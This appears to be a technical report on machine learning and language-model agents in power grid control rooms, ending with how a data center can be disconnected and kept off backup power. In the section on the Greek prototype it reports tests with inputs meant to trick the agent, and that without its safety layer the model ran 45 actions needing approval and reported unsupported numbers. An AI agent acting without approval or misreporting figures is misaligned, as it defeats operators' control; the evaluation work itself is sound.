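Dispatch is an optimization problem. Let Pᵢ be the output of generator i, Cᵢ(Pᵢ) the hourly cost of producing it, D the total demand, fₗ the flow on line l and Fₗ the most that line may carry. Leaving out the small losses in the wires, the problem is:

minimize C₁(P₁) + C₂(P₂) + … + Cₙ(Pₙ)

subject to

- P₁ + P₂ + … + Pₙ = D
- each generator staying between its minimum and maximum output
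- −Fₗ ≤ fₗ ≤ Fₗ for every line l

Suppose a city needs 600 MW. Plant A, outside the city, can produce up to 500 MW at $20 per megawatt-hour. Plant B, inside it, can produce up to 500 MW at $50. The cheapest plan takes 500 MW from A and 100 MW from B, for $15,000 an hour. If the line from A can carry only 400 MW, B has to produce 200 MW, and the cost rises to $18,000.

Conventional software solves this easily. The real problem is much larger because the flows must also stay within limits after any single failure. Choi and colleagues describe a model of the western grid with 19,268 lines, transformers and other branches. Checking every branch after each of 9,000 failures would mean calculating about 173 million flows. ERCOT says its own version of this calculation takes so long that it has to limit the scope of its real-time studies.

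A learned model can stand in for the solver. Engineers solve the problem thousands of times for different levels of demand, then train a neural network on the solutions to predict generator outputs directly from demand. The network answers in milliseconds, but the outputs it predicts might not add up to demand, or might overload a line. Conventional software therefore has to run the answer through the power flow equations and repair it, or fall back on the ordinary solver. This check establishes that a plan is safe under the power flow model, but showing that it is also the cheapest plan takes further calculation.

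Other researchers keep the solver and use machine learning to narrow its search. Most line limits don't affect the solution on a given day, so a model can predict which ones will matter and leave out the rest. If it wrongly leaves out the 400 MW limit in the example, the solver returns the $15,000 plan. A check of every line then finds 500 MW on a line rated for 400 MW. The solver runs again with the limit restored and gives the correct answer, so the mistake only adds a little time.

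A mistake about which failures to study is harder to recover from. *A Governance-Aware Large Language Model Orchestrated Agentic Digital Twin* (Mylonas, Foti and Varvarigos, 2026) describes a classifier for the Greek grid that uses the next day's expected demand and generation to estimate whether the grid could withstand the loss of a line. The classifier is a random forest, which combines the answers of many decision trees, and it was trained on full simulations. If a control room used a model like this to skip simulations, and it missed a dangerous failure, no later step would reveal the mistake. It is safer to use the model to decide which failures to simulate first, and still simulate the rest.

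These checks also assume that the input data are right. ERCOT found that most pricing anomalies in its real-time market came from faulty input data in the dispatch program. Its rule-based check could miss some of them for more than six months. In August 2025 it was developing a tool that combines statistical tests with learned models to find such errors sooner, and it called the early results promising.

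ERCOT listed machine learning for the dispatch calculation itself only as a potential use, with a preliminary estimate of the benefits. Anderson and colleagues found in 2024 that few, if any, utility control rooms used AI for contingency analysis. Together, these suggest that learned shortcuts are still mostly a research subject. A shortcut that passes its answer to a conventional solver would also be easy to remove, because the solver can do the whole calculation without it, though more slowly.

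### Sorting alarms and filling in missing measurements

The SCADA system raises an alarm when a measurement crosses a set limit or equipment changes state. One fault can set off dozens of alarms, because breakers open, nearby voltage drops and flow on other lines rises. The operator has to work out that these alarms have a single cause.

Choi and colleagues estimate that a transmission operator in Texas normally receives about 1,000 alarms a day, and could have received more than 100,000 a day, or more than one every second, during the February 2021 winter storm. They based these figures on the size of ERCOT's network, not on alarm logs. They also report that utilities have been asking software suppliers to fix alarm floods for more than a decade, with little progress.

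Alarm software can group alarms using a map of which equipment connects to which. If a line has tripped, the software can collect the alarms from both ends and list the likely cause above its consequences. A language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to produce text, can then summarize the alarms or answer an operator's question about them.

EPRI (2026) offers an alarm tool called aLLarMa for anyone to test. It stores alarms and equipment as a linked graph and lets operators ask questions in plain English. EPRI, its developer, claims that it speeds up decisions and improves the sorting of critical alarms, among other benefits. The US national laboratory behind eGridGPT has its own alarm dashboard, SEA-IT. Choi's *Control Room of the Future* describes it as running on a local AI model with Department of Energy funding. A local model would keep working if a distant data center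 lost power, including one that the control room had just disconnected.

Both tools inform operators by sorting and explaining alarms, and neither operates equipment. A wrong summary could still mislead an operator, particularly during a flood of alarms, when nobody has time to read the original list. The original alarms therefore need to stay easy to open.

Choi and colleagues also suggest using generative AI for state estimation. Engineers would hide some measurements during training, and the model would learn to fill them in from the rest. This could help on local networks that have few sensors.

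The report gives the example of a switch that the system records as open while measurements still show power flowing through it, and says that a type of neural network popular in this research handles this conflict poorly. A dispatcher confirming that a data center is off the grid has to look for the same conflict. A model that replaced the odd reading with a typical one might hide a breaker that had failed to open, so the dispatcher should also check the raw measurements.

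### Assistants that run the control room's own tools

An operator studying a problem often has to move data by hand between programs that use different formats and time intervals. Several laboratories are building language-model assistants to do this work.

The best-known American example is eGridGPT, from the National Renewable Energy Laboratory, now called the National Laboratory of the Rockies. An operator might ask whether the grid would stay stable after losing a power plant. The language model writes a short program that collects the files and runs the laboratory's simulation software. If the simulation shows cascading failures, the model can write another program to test whether changing generation or switching lines would prevent them. The operator then receives the results and a recommendation.

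The designers want to check the assistant's recommendations on a digital twin, a simulated copy of the grid that uses its real layout and measurements. The laboratory's twin runs on a commercial energy management system and can replay years of data from the western grid. A simulation can show that a proposed action would overload a line, but not whether the assistant understood the question. It can also give the wrong answer if the copy is out of date.

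eGridGPT is a research platform and belongs on the second step, since it is meant to recommend actions to an operator. Choi and colleagues expect that generative AI could identify and locate events faster and more accurately than human operators. That is a prediction by the tool's developers, and a convincing test would need to measure operators with and without the assistant.

The Genesis Mission, which the White House launched in November 2025 to apply AI to science and energy, is funding more tools to manage grid operations, speed up studies of new connections and support operators in real time (Larson, 2026, *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden*). ERCOT also sees a future role for language models in emergencies, when they could interpret the state of the grid and recommend actions "such as load shedding". Such a tool would advise on disconnecting customers, but the dispatcher would still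 give the order.

### Two tests of prototype agents

Mylonas and colleagues, from the Greek company UBITECH and the National Technical University of Athens, built an agent for transmission control rooms. An agent is a language model that can carry out a task in several steps by calling other programs. They tested theirs on a small digital twin of the Greek grid with 35 buses, the points where lines, generators and customers connect.

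Their language model chooses from an approved list of tools and fills in details such as the date or the line to study, but does no calculations itself. A separate layer of ordinary software checks each request. It blocks tools that are not on the list, stops the agent after a set number of steps, and holds any action with outside effects until an operator approves it. It also inserts every number in the answer from the tool's results, so the model can't make one up.

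The researchers ran each of the test's 118 tasks five times, for 590 runs in total. Some tasks required a measurement or a power flow calculation. Others contained errors, missing data or text meant to trick the model into breaking the rules. The agent completed 93.7% of the runs. When a task called for choosing an analysis tool, it chose correctly 96.5% of the time.

The safety layer enforced its rules in every run, blocking all 15 of the model's attempts to use tools that were not on its list. When the researchers removed the layer in a separate comparison, the same model carried out all 45 actions that should have waited for approval, and only 39.2% of its answers had numbers supported by the tools. The layer also enforced its rules with three other language models, over 1,416 runs in all. This is good evidence that the protection comes from the surrounding software, at least for the attacks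 tested.

The remaining mistakes came from eleven runs that used the wrong tool or the wrong details. In some, the operator asked about wind and received the solar figure, or asked about demand and received the generation forecast. Others returned results for the neighboring day or hour. The layer let these numbers through because they were genuine. Each number was labeled, so an operator who read the label could have caught the error.

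A mistake more worrying for disconnections occurred in three runs, when the agent proposed an action on only one of the two lines named in the task. The layer correctly held the proposal for approval but could not detect that the other line was missing. If a dispatcher overlooked a similar omission and approved a command to disconnect a data center with two incoming lines, the campus would stay on the grid.

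The test could not show how often a person would notice, because the testing software played the operator and approved the proposals. Mylonas and colleagues plan a study with people using the assistant in a simulated control room. A rule-based program with no language model completed 77.4% of the analysis tasks and the full system completed 92.5%, so much of the benefit came from well-made tools available through one menu. On the four-step scale, the assistant acts after approval, but only on a model of the grid.

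The second test produced much weaker results. In *Agentic Artificial Intelligence for Power Systems*, a study led from Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, Tsybina, Konjicija and Peles (2026) reviewed five existing agents for power grids and built their own with the same general design. Their agent does planning studies, which engineers carry out before a customer connects, rather than real-time operation. The researchers planned 480 runs, with ten attempts at each combination of two companies' language models, six tasks of rising difficulty and four grid sizes.

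The easiest task was to find where on the grid a new 100 MW customer could connect without breaking voltage or line limits, a question a data center developer might have. The next was to determine whether a new generator could support the voltage at each location. The OpenAI model solved both in all ten attempts, on grids of 100 and 1,000 buses. The DeepSeek model solved the generator task every time but the customer task in only half its attempts. In the failed attempts, it left out the customer's reactive power, the part of alternating current that affects voltage. The agent detected the omission and tried again, but because of a programming fault it received the same wrong results.

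None of the harder tasks succeeded. The third task was to add a 50 MW customer and determine what would happen if nearby equipment failed. The OpenAI agent spent its effort exploring the grid and working out what counted as a failure, and it never sent a case to the solver. Control rooms already run such studies routinely with conventional software. On grids of 10,000 and 100,000 buses, the agent returned no results even for the easy tasks. By comparison, the national laboratory's western grid model has 15,973 buses.

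Tsybina and colleagues attribute much of this to the code around the language model, which copied the entire grid for each case and sent the model more data than it could take in. A better language model alone would not have fixed these faults. A newer version of the software handles the two easy tasks on a 10,000-bus grid. Results from one prototype can't establish what a well-built agent could do.

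The two tests contradict each other less than they seem to, because the Greek agent mostly had to pick a ready-made tool, while the Oak Ridge agent had to assemble a study from smaller pieces. French work fits this pattern. The grid operator RTE has opened its simulation software to language models through a set of 34 tools, including two made for failure analysis. Picault and Goubet (2026), in *Orchestrating Power Grid Studies with Multi-Agent AI and MCP Servers*, report that in preliminary tests an agent completed a multi-step failure analysis on both standard test grids and RTE's own full-size grids. They give no success rate but plan to measure one. Agents seem to be most reliable when engineers have already built a tool for the job, which they will not have done for an unusual emergency.

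### What grid operators have in operation

The table places each use on the four-step scale and gives its status.

| Use | Who runs or develops it | Step | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battery and large-load forecasts | ERCOT, Texas | Informs | In use by August 2025 |
| Detection of faulty market prices | ERCOT, Texas | Informs | In development in August 2025 |
| Learned shortcuts for dispatch | Mainly researchers | Recommends, with a solver checking | Mostly papers |
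| Alarm assistants aLLarMa and SEA-IT | EPRI and a US national laboratory | Informs | Trial versions |
| eGridGPT | US national laboratory | Recommends | Research platform |
| Agent for grid studies | RTE, France | Recommends | Preliminary tests |
| Agent for control rooms | UBITECH and university researchers, Greece | Acts after approval | Prototype on a simulated grid |

None of these tools acts alone on a real grid. The conventional dispatch program sends targets to power plants automatically, but it solves equations rather than learning from examples. A report that "AI dispatches the grid" may be describing this kind of program.

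Forecasting is the most advanced use of machine learning in US grid control rooms. South Carolina's state-owned utility, Santee Cooper, has joined with Google to develop AI-driven forecasts, according to Utility Dive's *AI in the Power Sector*. PJM has experimented with several uses. *Insights from PJM Interconnection's Exploration of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) concluded that the technology's potential "will not be fully realized overnight" and described five needs a company must meet to deploy and sustain AI.

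ERCOT says progress is slow because its data are often incomplete, inconsistent or scattered among departments, and few of its staff have training in machine learning. Cybersecurity rules also limit its use of cloud computing, so it may have to buy its own powerful computers. Models need regular retuning because the grid keeps changing. These problems slow down forecasting tools but are much more serious for software that would operate equipment.

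European operators are in a similar position. Open Climate Fix, a British nonprofit, supplies the National Energy System Operator with solar forecasts from a neural network that uses satellite images of clouds. RTE's agent is at an earlier stage. Picault and Goubet want an expert to approve the study plan and check the results, and they list reliability over long tasks among the problems to solve before anyone uses such agents in operation.

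China is harder to assess. Its two main grid companies, State Grid and China Southern Power Grid, have both announced large AI models for the power industry and include dispatch among the uses, but their accounts are promotional and don't make clear whether a dispatcher approves each instruction. Published research describes more limited systems. GAIA, a language model for dispatch from researchers in China, Hong Kong and Singapore, is the only one of the five agents in Tsybina and colleagues' review listed as not carrying out commands. Its developers tested it on standard grids of 14 to 118 buses, and it doesn't connect to the software that calculates power flows.

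None of the research described here documents a machine learning system issuing a real dispatch order on a transmission grid without a person's approval. This is weak evidence that it has never happened, since companies don't publish everything they run and the Chinese reports are hard to check. The evidence is stronger for the control rooms that would handle an order to disconnect an American data center, because ERCOT and PJM have publicly described their uses of AI and neither description includes such a system.

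### What NERC has said

In November 2024, NERC published a white paper on AI in real-time operations. It treated machine learning as an aid to human operators, who should stay responsible for decisions, and warned about poor data, cybersecurity and excessive trust in the software's answers. The paper is not binding on utilities. Because it predates the AI agents of 2025 and 2026, it barely covers software that can plan and carry out a series of steps.

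NERC's main publications on AI since then concern data centers as customers. It published a white paper on the risks of large loads in July 2025 and a second-level alert that September. In May 2026 it issued an alert at its highest level. The alert set out seven actions for grid companies and gave them until August 3 to respond, according to the *CMEP Monthly Update Letter May 2026* (2026) from ReliabilityFirst, which enforces NERC's standards in part of the eastern United States. NERC also released a voluntary guideline on large loads.

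FERC then made part of this work compulsory. POWER Magazine's *FERC Orders Mandatory NERC Reliability Standards* (2026) reports that on July 16, 2026, FERC ordered NERC to file mandatory standards for computing loads by the end of the year. NERC must also propose rules for registering the organizations responsible for these loads. Registration could make data centers directly subject to standards that now apply to them only through their utilities. The order responds to data centers that change their power use within seconds, and it doesn't regulate control room software.

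EPRI is leading an industry effort to fill that gap, SAFERai.power, which it announced in August (EPRI, 2026). The initiative plans an open-source tool to judge whether an AI system is ready for use at a utility. Its framework will cover ways that AI can fail and how much autonomy a system has. The founding members include NERC, PJM and the grid operator for much of the Midwest, according to T&D World's *EPRI Launches AI Risk Assessment Initiative for Electric Utilities*. New York State's audit of its utilities also raised concerns, warning of a "growing dependency" on AI. Until the initiative's members finish their work, each utility has to decide largely for itself how much testing a control room assistant needs before an operator relies on it.

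## What does the grid already switch without asking a person?

The machine learning tools in control rooms mostly leave the action to a person, but grid companies have never relied on people for the fastest actions. A short circuit can ruin a transformer within seconds, before a dispatcher can respond, so closed-loop systems operate equipment without a person approving each action. Most of these systems follow rules that engineers wrote in advance, and a few use optimization or machine learning. They matter when disconnecting a data center if they could close the breaker again, or if they are needed to keep the grid stable afterward.

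### Protection relays

A protection relay is a device in a substation that measures current and voltage and opens a breaker when it detects a fault, such as a tree touching a line. One common type compares the current entering a line with the current leaving it. The two match on a healthy line, so if 9,000 amperes enter and almost none leave, there is a fault somewhere in between. A modern relay typically detects this in about 20 milliseconds, and the breaker takes another 30 to 50 milliseconds to interrupt the current. Backup relays further away wait longer, often about 0.3 seconds, so that the nearest breaker can act first and fewer customers lose power.

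A dispatcher can't stop a relay while it is responding to a fault. Engineers can block a relay before planned work, usually after checking that a backup is in service. Once the breaker has opened, the dispatcher can close it remotely, but the relay will open it again if the fault is still there. After a serious fault, such as one inside a transformer, a lockout relay holds the breaker open until somebody resets it, usually at the substation.

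Many faults on overhead lines, such as those caused by lightning, disappear within moments, so relays often close the breaker again after a short wait. This automatic reclosing normally happens only when a relay opened the breaker, so it doesn't undo a dispatcher's command to open it.

The dispatcher can open a healthy breaker at any time, whether or not a relay detects a fault. But if a breaker has lost too much of the gas it uses to interrupt the current, its mechanism locks, because opening could destroy the breaker. The dispatcher then has to open the breakers around it instead.

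### Emergency schemes written in advance

Some failures need a response at several substations at once. Engineers prepare for them with remedial action schemes, which detect a specific combination of failures and carry out a planned response, typically within a second.

Suppose two lines carry 1,800 MW from a group of hydroelectric plants to a city, and each line can carry 1,000 MW. If one fails, an automatic scheme immediately disconnects 800 MW of generation so that the other line doesn't overload. Engineers can write the scheme as a short table that lists the failed line, the power flowing before the failure and the breakers to open. The relays that shed load when the frequency falls also follow rules set in advance.

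Dispatchers control these schemes beforehand, arming a scheme when the flow is high enough to need it and disarming it for maintenance. In the example, disarming it would mean holding the total flow to 1,000 MW, because nothing would then protect the surviving line. Once a scheme has acted, dispatchers can only deal with the result.

A scheme of this kind could also disconnect a data center when a nearby line fails. People would have chosen the data center months or years earlier, and the scheme would open the same breakers a dispatcher would use to carry out a disconnection order.

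### Keeping the frequency steady

When the frequency rises after a large customer disconnects, the governor, a controller on each generating unit, starts to reduce the unit's output within a second or two. In North America, governors commonly follow a 5% rule, under which a frequency change of 5%, or 3 hertz, would move a unit through its full range. If generators rated at 60,000 MW all follow this rule and a 1,000 MW campus disconnects, the frequency settles higher by about:

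3 × 1,000 / 60,000 = 0.05 hertz

The real figure would be somewhat higher, because some plants don't respond and governors don't react to very small changes. It would still be far from the levels at which power plants disconnect to prevent equipment damage.

Governors stop the rise but don't bring the frequency back to 60 hertz. A program in the control room called automatic generation control does that by sending new targets to selected power plants and batteries every few seconds. It works from a control error, which combines the region's unplanned exports with the frequency change:

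control error = (actual exports − planned exports) + K × (frequency − 60)

K is the region's expected response in megawatts per hertz. Suppose the 60,000 MW is split equally between two connected regions, so K is 10,000 for each, and the campus was in the first region. Governors in each region reduce output by 500 MW. The first region has lost 1,000 MW of demand but only 500 MW of generation, so it exports 500 MW more than planned. Its control error is 500 + 10,000 × 0.05, or 1,000 MW, which equals the demand it lost. The second region exports 500 MW less than planned, so its control error is −500 + 500, or zero. So only the first region has to lower its generation further, which takes several minutes.

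In France, batteries are taking over part of primary reserve, the first response to a frequency change, which plants and batteries must deliver within 30 seconds. Batteries now cover 40 to 50% of the French requirement, according to RTE (2025). Ten years earlier, nuclear, thermal and hydroelectric plants had to hold back some of their output to provide this reserve. The French energy regulator, CRE, counted 689 MW of batteries certified for primary reserve in 2024, more than the national need of 486 MW (*Rapport Indicateurs smartgrids 2025*, 2025).

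A dispatcher can suspend automatic generation control and phone instructions to power plants, though this is slower and less precise. Plant staff can also take a unit off the automatic signal and set its output themselves. Governors keep working because they respond to the frequency at the plant and don't need a signal from the control room.

### Restoring power on local lines

When a distribution line, or feeder, fails, restoration software automatically finds the damaged section, isolates it and reconnects everyone else. The industry calls this fault location, isolation and service restoration, and it typically takes one to five minutes.

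Suppose a tree falls on the middle of a feeder. The breaker at the substation opens, recloses once or twice and then stays open because the fault is still there. Software locates the damage between the last sensor along the line that recorded the high fault current and the next one, which didn't. It opens the switches on both sides of that section, then closes the substation breaker to restore the customers upstream. To restore those downstream, it can close a tie switch, a normally open connection to a neighboring feeder, after checking that the feeder has enough spare capacity.

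These rules are fixed, but a dispatcher can override them by turning off restoration for one feeder or by having the software propose each step for approval. The automation works only where the utility has installed remotely controlled switches. CRE reports that French utilities decide where to install them site by site, weighing the likelihood of faults and the number of customers affected against the cost.

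### Opening a feeder on purpose

A dispatcher might also open a feeder deliberately. Suppose one feeder serves a small data center that uses 3 MW and homes that use 2 MW. The data center has a dangerous electrical fault that its own equipment has failed to clear, so the dispatcher opens the feeder's breaker at the substation. The neighboring feeder has 6 MW to spare. If the restoration software treated this like a storm outage, it could close the tie switch and reconnect the data center a minute later.

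Most central restoration software avoids this because it starts only when a breaker has tripped and the sensors have recorded fault current. A breaker opened on command meets neither condition. In some simpler schemes without central software, the tie switch closes by itself when one side has been without voltage for a set time. These schemes can't distinguish a deliberate opening from a fault, so the dispatcher has to disable them before opening the breaker.

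The dispatcher also tags each switch that must stay open. A tag is a record of who placed it, when and why, and it blocks certain commands, usually the command to close. It appears on the screen as a mark beside the switch. The main copy is in the SCADA database or the distribution management system connected to it, and utilities normally copy the database to a backup control center.

The restoration software checks for tags when it plans its steps and leaves out any tagged switch. SCADA should also reject any command to close a tagged switch, whether a person or a program sent it. In this example, the dispatcher has to tag both the breaker and the tie switch, because a tag on the breaker alone wouldn't stop power from arriving through the neighboring feeder. A crew can then open the data center's own switch, after which the dispatcher can remove the tags and restore the homes.

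Some switches also store a tag in their own controllers, so the block remains if the communication link fails. A crew on site can set the switch to local control, which disables remote commands, then padlock the handle and hang a physical tag on it. When crews work on a dead line, US workplace safety rules require tags wherever someone could operate the switches, and normally require the utility to disable automatic and remote closing. The utility removes the tags only after the crews report that they are clear of the line.

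This arrangement depends on the restoration software reading the same tags as SCADA. Cassiadoro, Kincic and colleagues (2021) found in *High Value Opportunities to Advance Automation in Electric Grid Control Rooms* that control room tools had limited connections with each other, so staff had to compare their outputs themselves. They proposed software that would simulate planned switching, both in the intended order and out of order, to find conflicts before anyone operates equipment. A utility that keeps restoration software separate from SCADA can run a simpler test by tagging a switch in a simulated outage and checking that the software does not operate it.

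A data center with its own transmission connection usually has no tie switch to a neighboring street-level line, and the software that restores those lines doesn't control its breakers. The dispatcher opens the breakers on every incoming line and tags them in SCADA so that another dispatcher doesn't close one by mistake. If one line were left connected, the data center might switch to it at once, because large customers often have equipment that does this automatically.

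### Home batteries, car chargers and solar panels

A distributed energy management system coordinates more small devices than a dispatcher could operate one at a time. Utilities own some of these systems, and energy companies run others to manage their customers' batteries and car chargers.

A car that needs 30 kilowatt-hours by 7 a.m. takes a little over four hours to charge at 7 kilowatts. If the owner plugs it in at 9 p.m., charging software can choose the cheapest four or five of the ten hours available. For a large fleet, the software forecasts prices and household demand, often with machine learning, then uses an optimization program to schedule each device. Schedules can change every few minutes, and batteries that provide frequency reserve respond within seconds.

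These fleets have grown large enough to matter to a grid operator. On July 29, 2025, companies and utilities in California discharged more than 100,000 home batteries together and supplied an average of about 535 MW for two hours, enough for seven 75 MW data centers. The British supplier Octopus Energy said in 2024 that its software was managing more than 1,000 MW of household devices, many of them electric cars. France is much further behind on chargers. CRE reports that only 0.1 MW of charging capacity was certified to help balance the grid in 2024, the same as in 2021.

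In most of these programs, a household can override the software by opting out through an app, and the energy company can stop a schedule for the whole fleet. A grid operator has no direct control of the devices, so it usually has to ask the energy company to act. A device that loses its connection typically follows a default setting until it reconnects.

Utilities are also building systems of this kind for their own control rooms. Enedis, which runs most of France's local networks, plans to install one in all its regional control centers in the first half of 2027. CRE describes it as helping staff find and fix overloads, but it can also control equipment that has a working link. Most French solar panels on low-voltage lines don't have one, and their capacity rose from 5,500 MW in 2021 to 11,500 MW in 2024. In some areas, Enedis already has too little controllable generation to relieve local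 overloads.

### Fixed rules and learned control

Engineers can predict what a remedial action scheme will do by reading the written rules in its table. A neural network that learned its responses from examples can also give the same answer every time it receives the same input, but engineers can't work out that answer from written rules beforehand. They have to test the network on many cases and judge whether the results will hold for others.

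Parisot's *New Zonal Adaptive Automaton (NAZA)* (2025) describes France's automated zone controllers as a layer between protection relays, which act in milliseconds, and the control room, which plans over minutes to days. Each controller covers about ten substations on the 63,000-volt and 90,000-volt lines that connect many wind and solar farms. It uses model predictive control, in which a program predicts from equations for the zone how power flows would respond to possible actions, carries out the best immediate action and then calculates again.

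*Model predictive control framework for congestion management with large batteries* describes RTE's plan for the first controllers, in which a local program sends orders to a battery and power plants every five seconds. Suppose a line can carry 100 MW permanently and somewhat more for a few minutes, and a gust raises its flow to 108 MW. The controller can charge a 12 MW battery with the extra 8 MW, or reduce the wind farms' output if the battery is full. The program has no forecast, so a separate scheduler decides when to empty the battery in advance and tests what would happen if a line failed.

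A 2018 paper, *Zonal congestion management mixing large battery storage systems and generation curtailment*, tested this approach only in simulation. France had three zone controllers in service by the end of 2022 and 15 by the end of 2024, according to the regulator, CRE, whose targets add another 50 from 2025 to 2028. These controllers are good evidence that closed-loop optimization can work on a real transmission grid, but they aren't evidence about learned control, because engineers wrote their equations and limits.

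The clearest example of machine learning in a grid control room comes from China. *On Training Effective Reinforcement Learning Agents for Real-time Power Grid Operation* (Diao, Shi and colleagues, 2020) describes software that a State Grid company in Jiangsu province installed in its control center in November 2019. The software uses reinforcement learning, which means it learned by trying actions in a simulator and receiving a score for each result. It earned points for reducing the power lost in the lines and lost points if voltages or flows went outside their limits. Every five minutes, it calculated new voltage settings for 12 generators at five power plants around the city of Zhangjiagang.

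The researchers collected 7,249 snapshots of the real grid between December 3, 2019, and January 13, 2020. The program found valid settings for all but about 43 of them (99.41%) and reduced line losses by an average of 3.6%. Voltage was outside its limits in 1,019 snapshots, and the program fully corrected 1,014 of these. It calculated each answer in less than 20 milliseconds.

These results are weaker evidence than they first appear. The paper describes them as numerical simulations on real snapshots, and they don't show that the power plants followed the settings. The researchers also added copies of the snapshots and shuffled everything before setting aside a fifth for testing, so many test cases probably also appeared in training. The company updated the program twice a week, so a test of one version wouldn't fully cover the next. The paper mentions a closed-loop pilot, then under way,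 that would switch voltage equipment in a small zone on the program's instructions, but gives no results. The company may have gone further since 2020.

Emergency control by machine learning has less evidence behind it. Huang, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Adaptive Power System Emergency Control using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained a program to cut off customers when voltage falls. A conventional scheme cuts a fixed amount of demand when voltage stays below a threshold for a set time, while a learned one can adjust to the situation. They reported excellent performance, but tested the program on two small standard grid models, one with four generators and one with 39 connection points.

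Since 2019, researchers have also competed to train programs that reroute power by changing connections inside substations. *Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) surveys this work, reports its own experiments on a 14-point model, and calls the gap between test cases and real grids a significant challenge. *RL2Grid* (2025) presents test problems that university researchers built with European grid operators, and reports that existing methods struggle with the strict physical limits and long time horizons of real grids.

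Cassiadoro and colleagues wrote in 2021 that very little of the machine learning research on the US grid had reached live operation. They also listed operators' requirements for accepting a new tool, including the ability to take manual control if it fails. *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems*, a 2026 survey by Al-Refai, Shahbaz and colleagues, found that AI agents still lack safety guarantees for conditions that differ from their training. A voltage controller trained only on snapshots with a 1,000 MW campus connected would face such a condition if the campus were suddenly lost.

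### How much of this affects a single disconnection

The table shows what each system could do after a dispatcher deliberately disconnects a data center.

| System | Typical reaction time | Could it restore the supply? | Role after the disconnection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protection relays | Under 0.1 seconds | Not normally, since reclosing follows a relay's own trip | Clear any new fault |
| Remedial action schemes | About a second | Not normally | Act if the change triggers a listed condition |
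| Governors and automatic generation control | Seconds to minutes | No | Reduce generation to match demand |
| French zone controllers | Every few seconds | No | Use batteries or cut wind and solar output if lines overload |
| Local restoration software | One to five minutes | Possibly, on a street-level line without tags | None for a site on its own transmission line |
| Home battery and charger fleets | Seconds to minutes | No | Can absorb some surplus power |

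Only local restoration could plausibly reverse a disconnection order, and it would rarely affect a large AI data center. The other systems mostly help the grid adjust afterwards. For example, a data center in a French wind region uses some of the power that would otherwise leave the area. If a dispatcher disconnected it, exports could rise by 75 MW or more, and the zone controller might have to cut the output of nearby wind farms within seconds.

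This help matters more for larger customers. On the 60,000 MW grid in the earlier example, losing 75 MW would change the frequency by about 0.004 hertz, too little for most governors to respond, so automatic generation control would correct it along with ordinary changes in demand. Losing 1,000 MW would need the governors as well, and the voltage near the site would rise because the lines were suddenly carrying much less power. Disconnecting the site in stages is gentler, and the simplest way is to ask the data center to lower its demand in steps before the breaker opens. If it refuses, the dispatcher can open the incoming lines one at a time, but only if each line supplies a separate part of the site.

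## Can a data center be cut off without the help of its own software?

A utility can disconnect a data center from the grid without any help from the site because it controls the breakers on the incoming lines. Opening them cuts off grid power, but the computers usually keep running on the batteries and generators that most data centers have.

The control room can also ask the data center to ramp down, which means lowering its demand over several minutes. A ramp disturbs the grid much less than opening a breaker, but it happens only if the site's staff or software carry it out.

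### What happens inside after the breaker opens

Data centers connect their computers to an uninterruptible power supply, or UPS, which switches to batteries as soon as the grid voltage falls. NERC's *Incident Review*, published in January 2025, describes the common designs. Some data centers use large units that each serve 2 to 5 megawatts, and others put many small units of 3 to 4 kilowatts in the computer racks. The batteries only have to last through a short disturbance or until a backup generator starts. A third design uses a spinning flywheel to carry the load while a diesel engine starts.

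Batteries typically last one to fifteen minutes at full load, and diesel generators usually take over in less than a minute. After that, the running time depends on fuel. The Uptime Institute, which certifies data centers, requires enough fuel on site for 12 hours, and many operators store enough for one to three days. They also arrange deliveries, so a site can keep running as long as fuel keeps arriving.

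Opening the breaker therefore doesn't stop an AI system on a site with full backup power. The computing can continue until the fuel runs out or somebody stops the generators. On July 10, 2024, about 1,260 MW of data centers in Northern Virginia moved to their backup systems and stayed off the grid for hours, according to NERC.

A diesel generator burns roughly 70 gallons of fuel for each megawatt-hour, so a 200 MW campus running on diesel generators would need about 14,000 gallons an hour, or 672,000 gallons for two days. A large road tanker carries about 9,000 gallons, so the campus would need about three tankers every two hours to keep its fuel level steady. If officials could stop those deliveries, they could cut off the campus's power without entering the building, but they would have to wait for the tanks to empty.

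Some AI sites have much less backup power. Microsoft said in November 2025 that its Atlanta AI data center has no backup generators or UPS systems for its AI processors, because the local grid is reliable enough. Opening the breakers there should stop the processors at once. By contrast, a campus with its own gas power plant may barely be affected by losing the grid, and would run until someone shut down the plant or cut off its gas supply.

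People can also stop the backup power by hand. Generators normally have emergency stop buttons, and their fuel lines have valves. A 200 MW campus would need 80 generators of 2.5 MW each, so this would take a team that knew the site. Many computer rooms also have an emergency power-off switch that disconnects both grid and battery power. None of these controls is connected to the utility's control room, so somebody has to be on the site. Grid operators normally want the backup generators to run. *The Record We Won't Know for Sixty Days* (kilovar1959, 2026) counts three occasions by early July 2026 on which PJM obtained federal authority to call on standby generators.

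Crews working near a disconnected site also have to treat the line as live until they have tested it. In July 2026, a Virginia data center sent current into a damaged line three times, according to preliminary findings from Dominion, the local utility.

### Why a sudden loss of demand disturbs the grid

When a large customer disconnects, the power it was using becomes a surplus that speeds up the spinning generators. The formula given earlier for the initial rise in frequency is easier to use with the energy stored in those generators as a single figure, which takes the place of H × S:

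initial rate = lost power × nominal frequency / (2 × stored rotational energy)

The factor of 2 appears because the energy in a spinning mass grows with the square of its speed, so a 1% increase in speed stores about 2% more energy.

Suppose a 60-hertz grid stores 200,000 megawatt-seconds and suddenly loses 2,600 MW of demand:

2,600 × 60 / (2 × 200,000) = 0.39 hertz per second

In the first second, the surplus adds 2,600 megawatt-seconds, or 1.3% of the stored energy. The generators speed up by half that percentage, which raises the grid's frequency by 0.39 hertz (0.65% of 60 hertz).

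The assumed figure is realistic for Texas. *Status Update* (Kang, 2026) describes an ERCOT study of large electronic customers. The study's main case had about 201,000 megawatt-seconds of stored energy, which also gives a rate of 0.39 hertz per second. A second case had 174,000, which raises the rate to 0.45.

Actual conditions can be worse. ERCOT's *Inertia* (2018), last revised in December 2024, gives the lowest inertia of 2024 as 130,000 megawatt-seconds. The record low was 109,000, at midnight on March 22, 2021. At that level, losing 2,600 MW of demand would raise the frequency at 0.72 hertz per second. The lows come at night in spring and fall, when demand is low and wind and solar supply much of it. Wind turbines, solar panels and batteries connect through electronics and add no inertia. ERCOT's control room monitors inertia continuously and starts more generators if it falls below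 105,000.

The formula covers only the first moments. How far the frequency finally rises depends on how much the governors can lower the output of power plants. When demand is low at night, many plants may already be running close to their minimum output.

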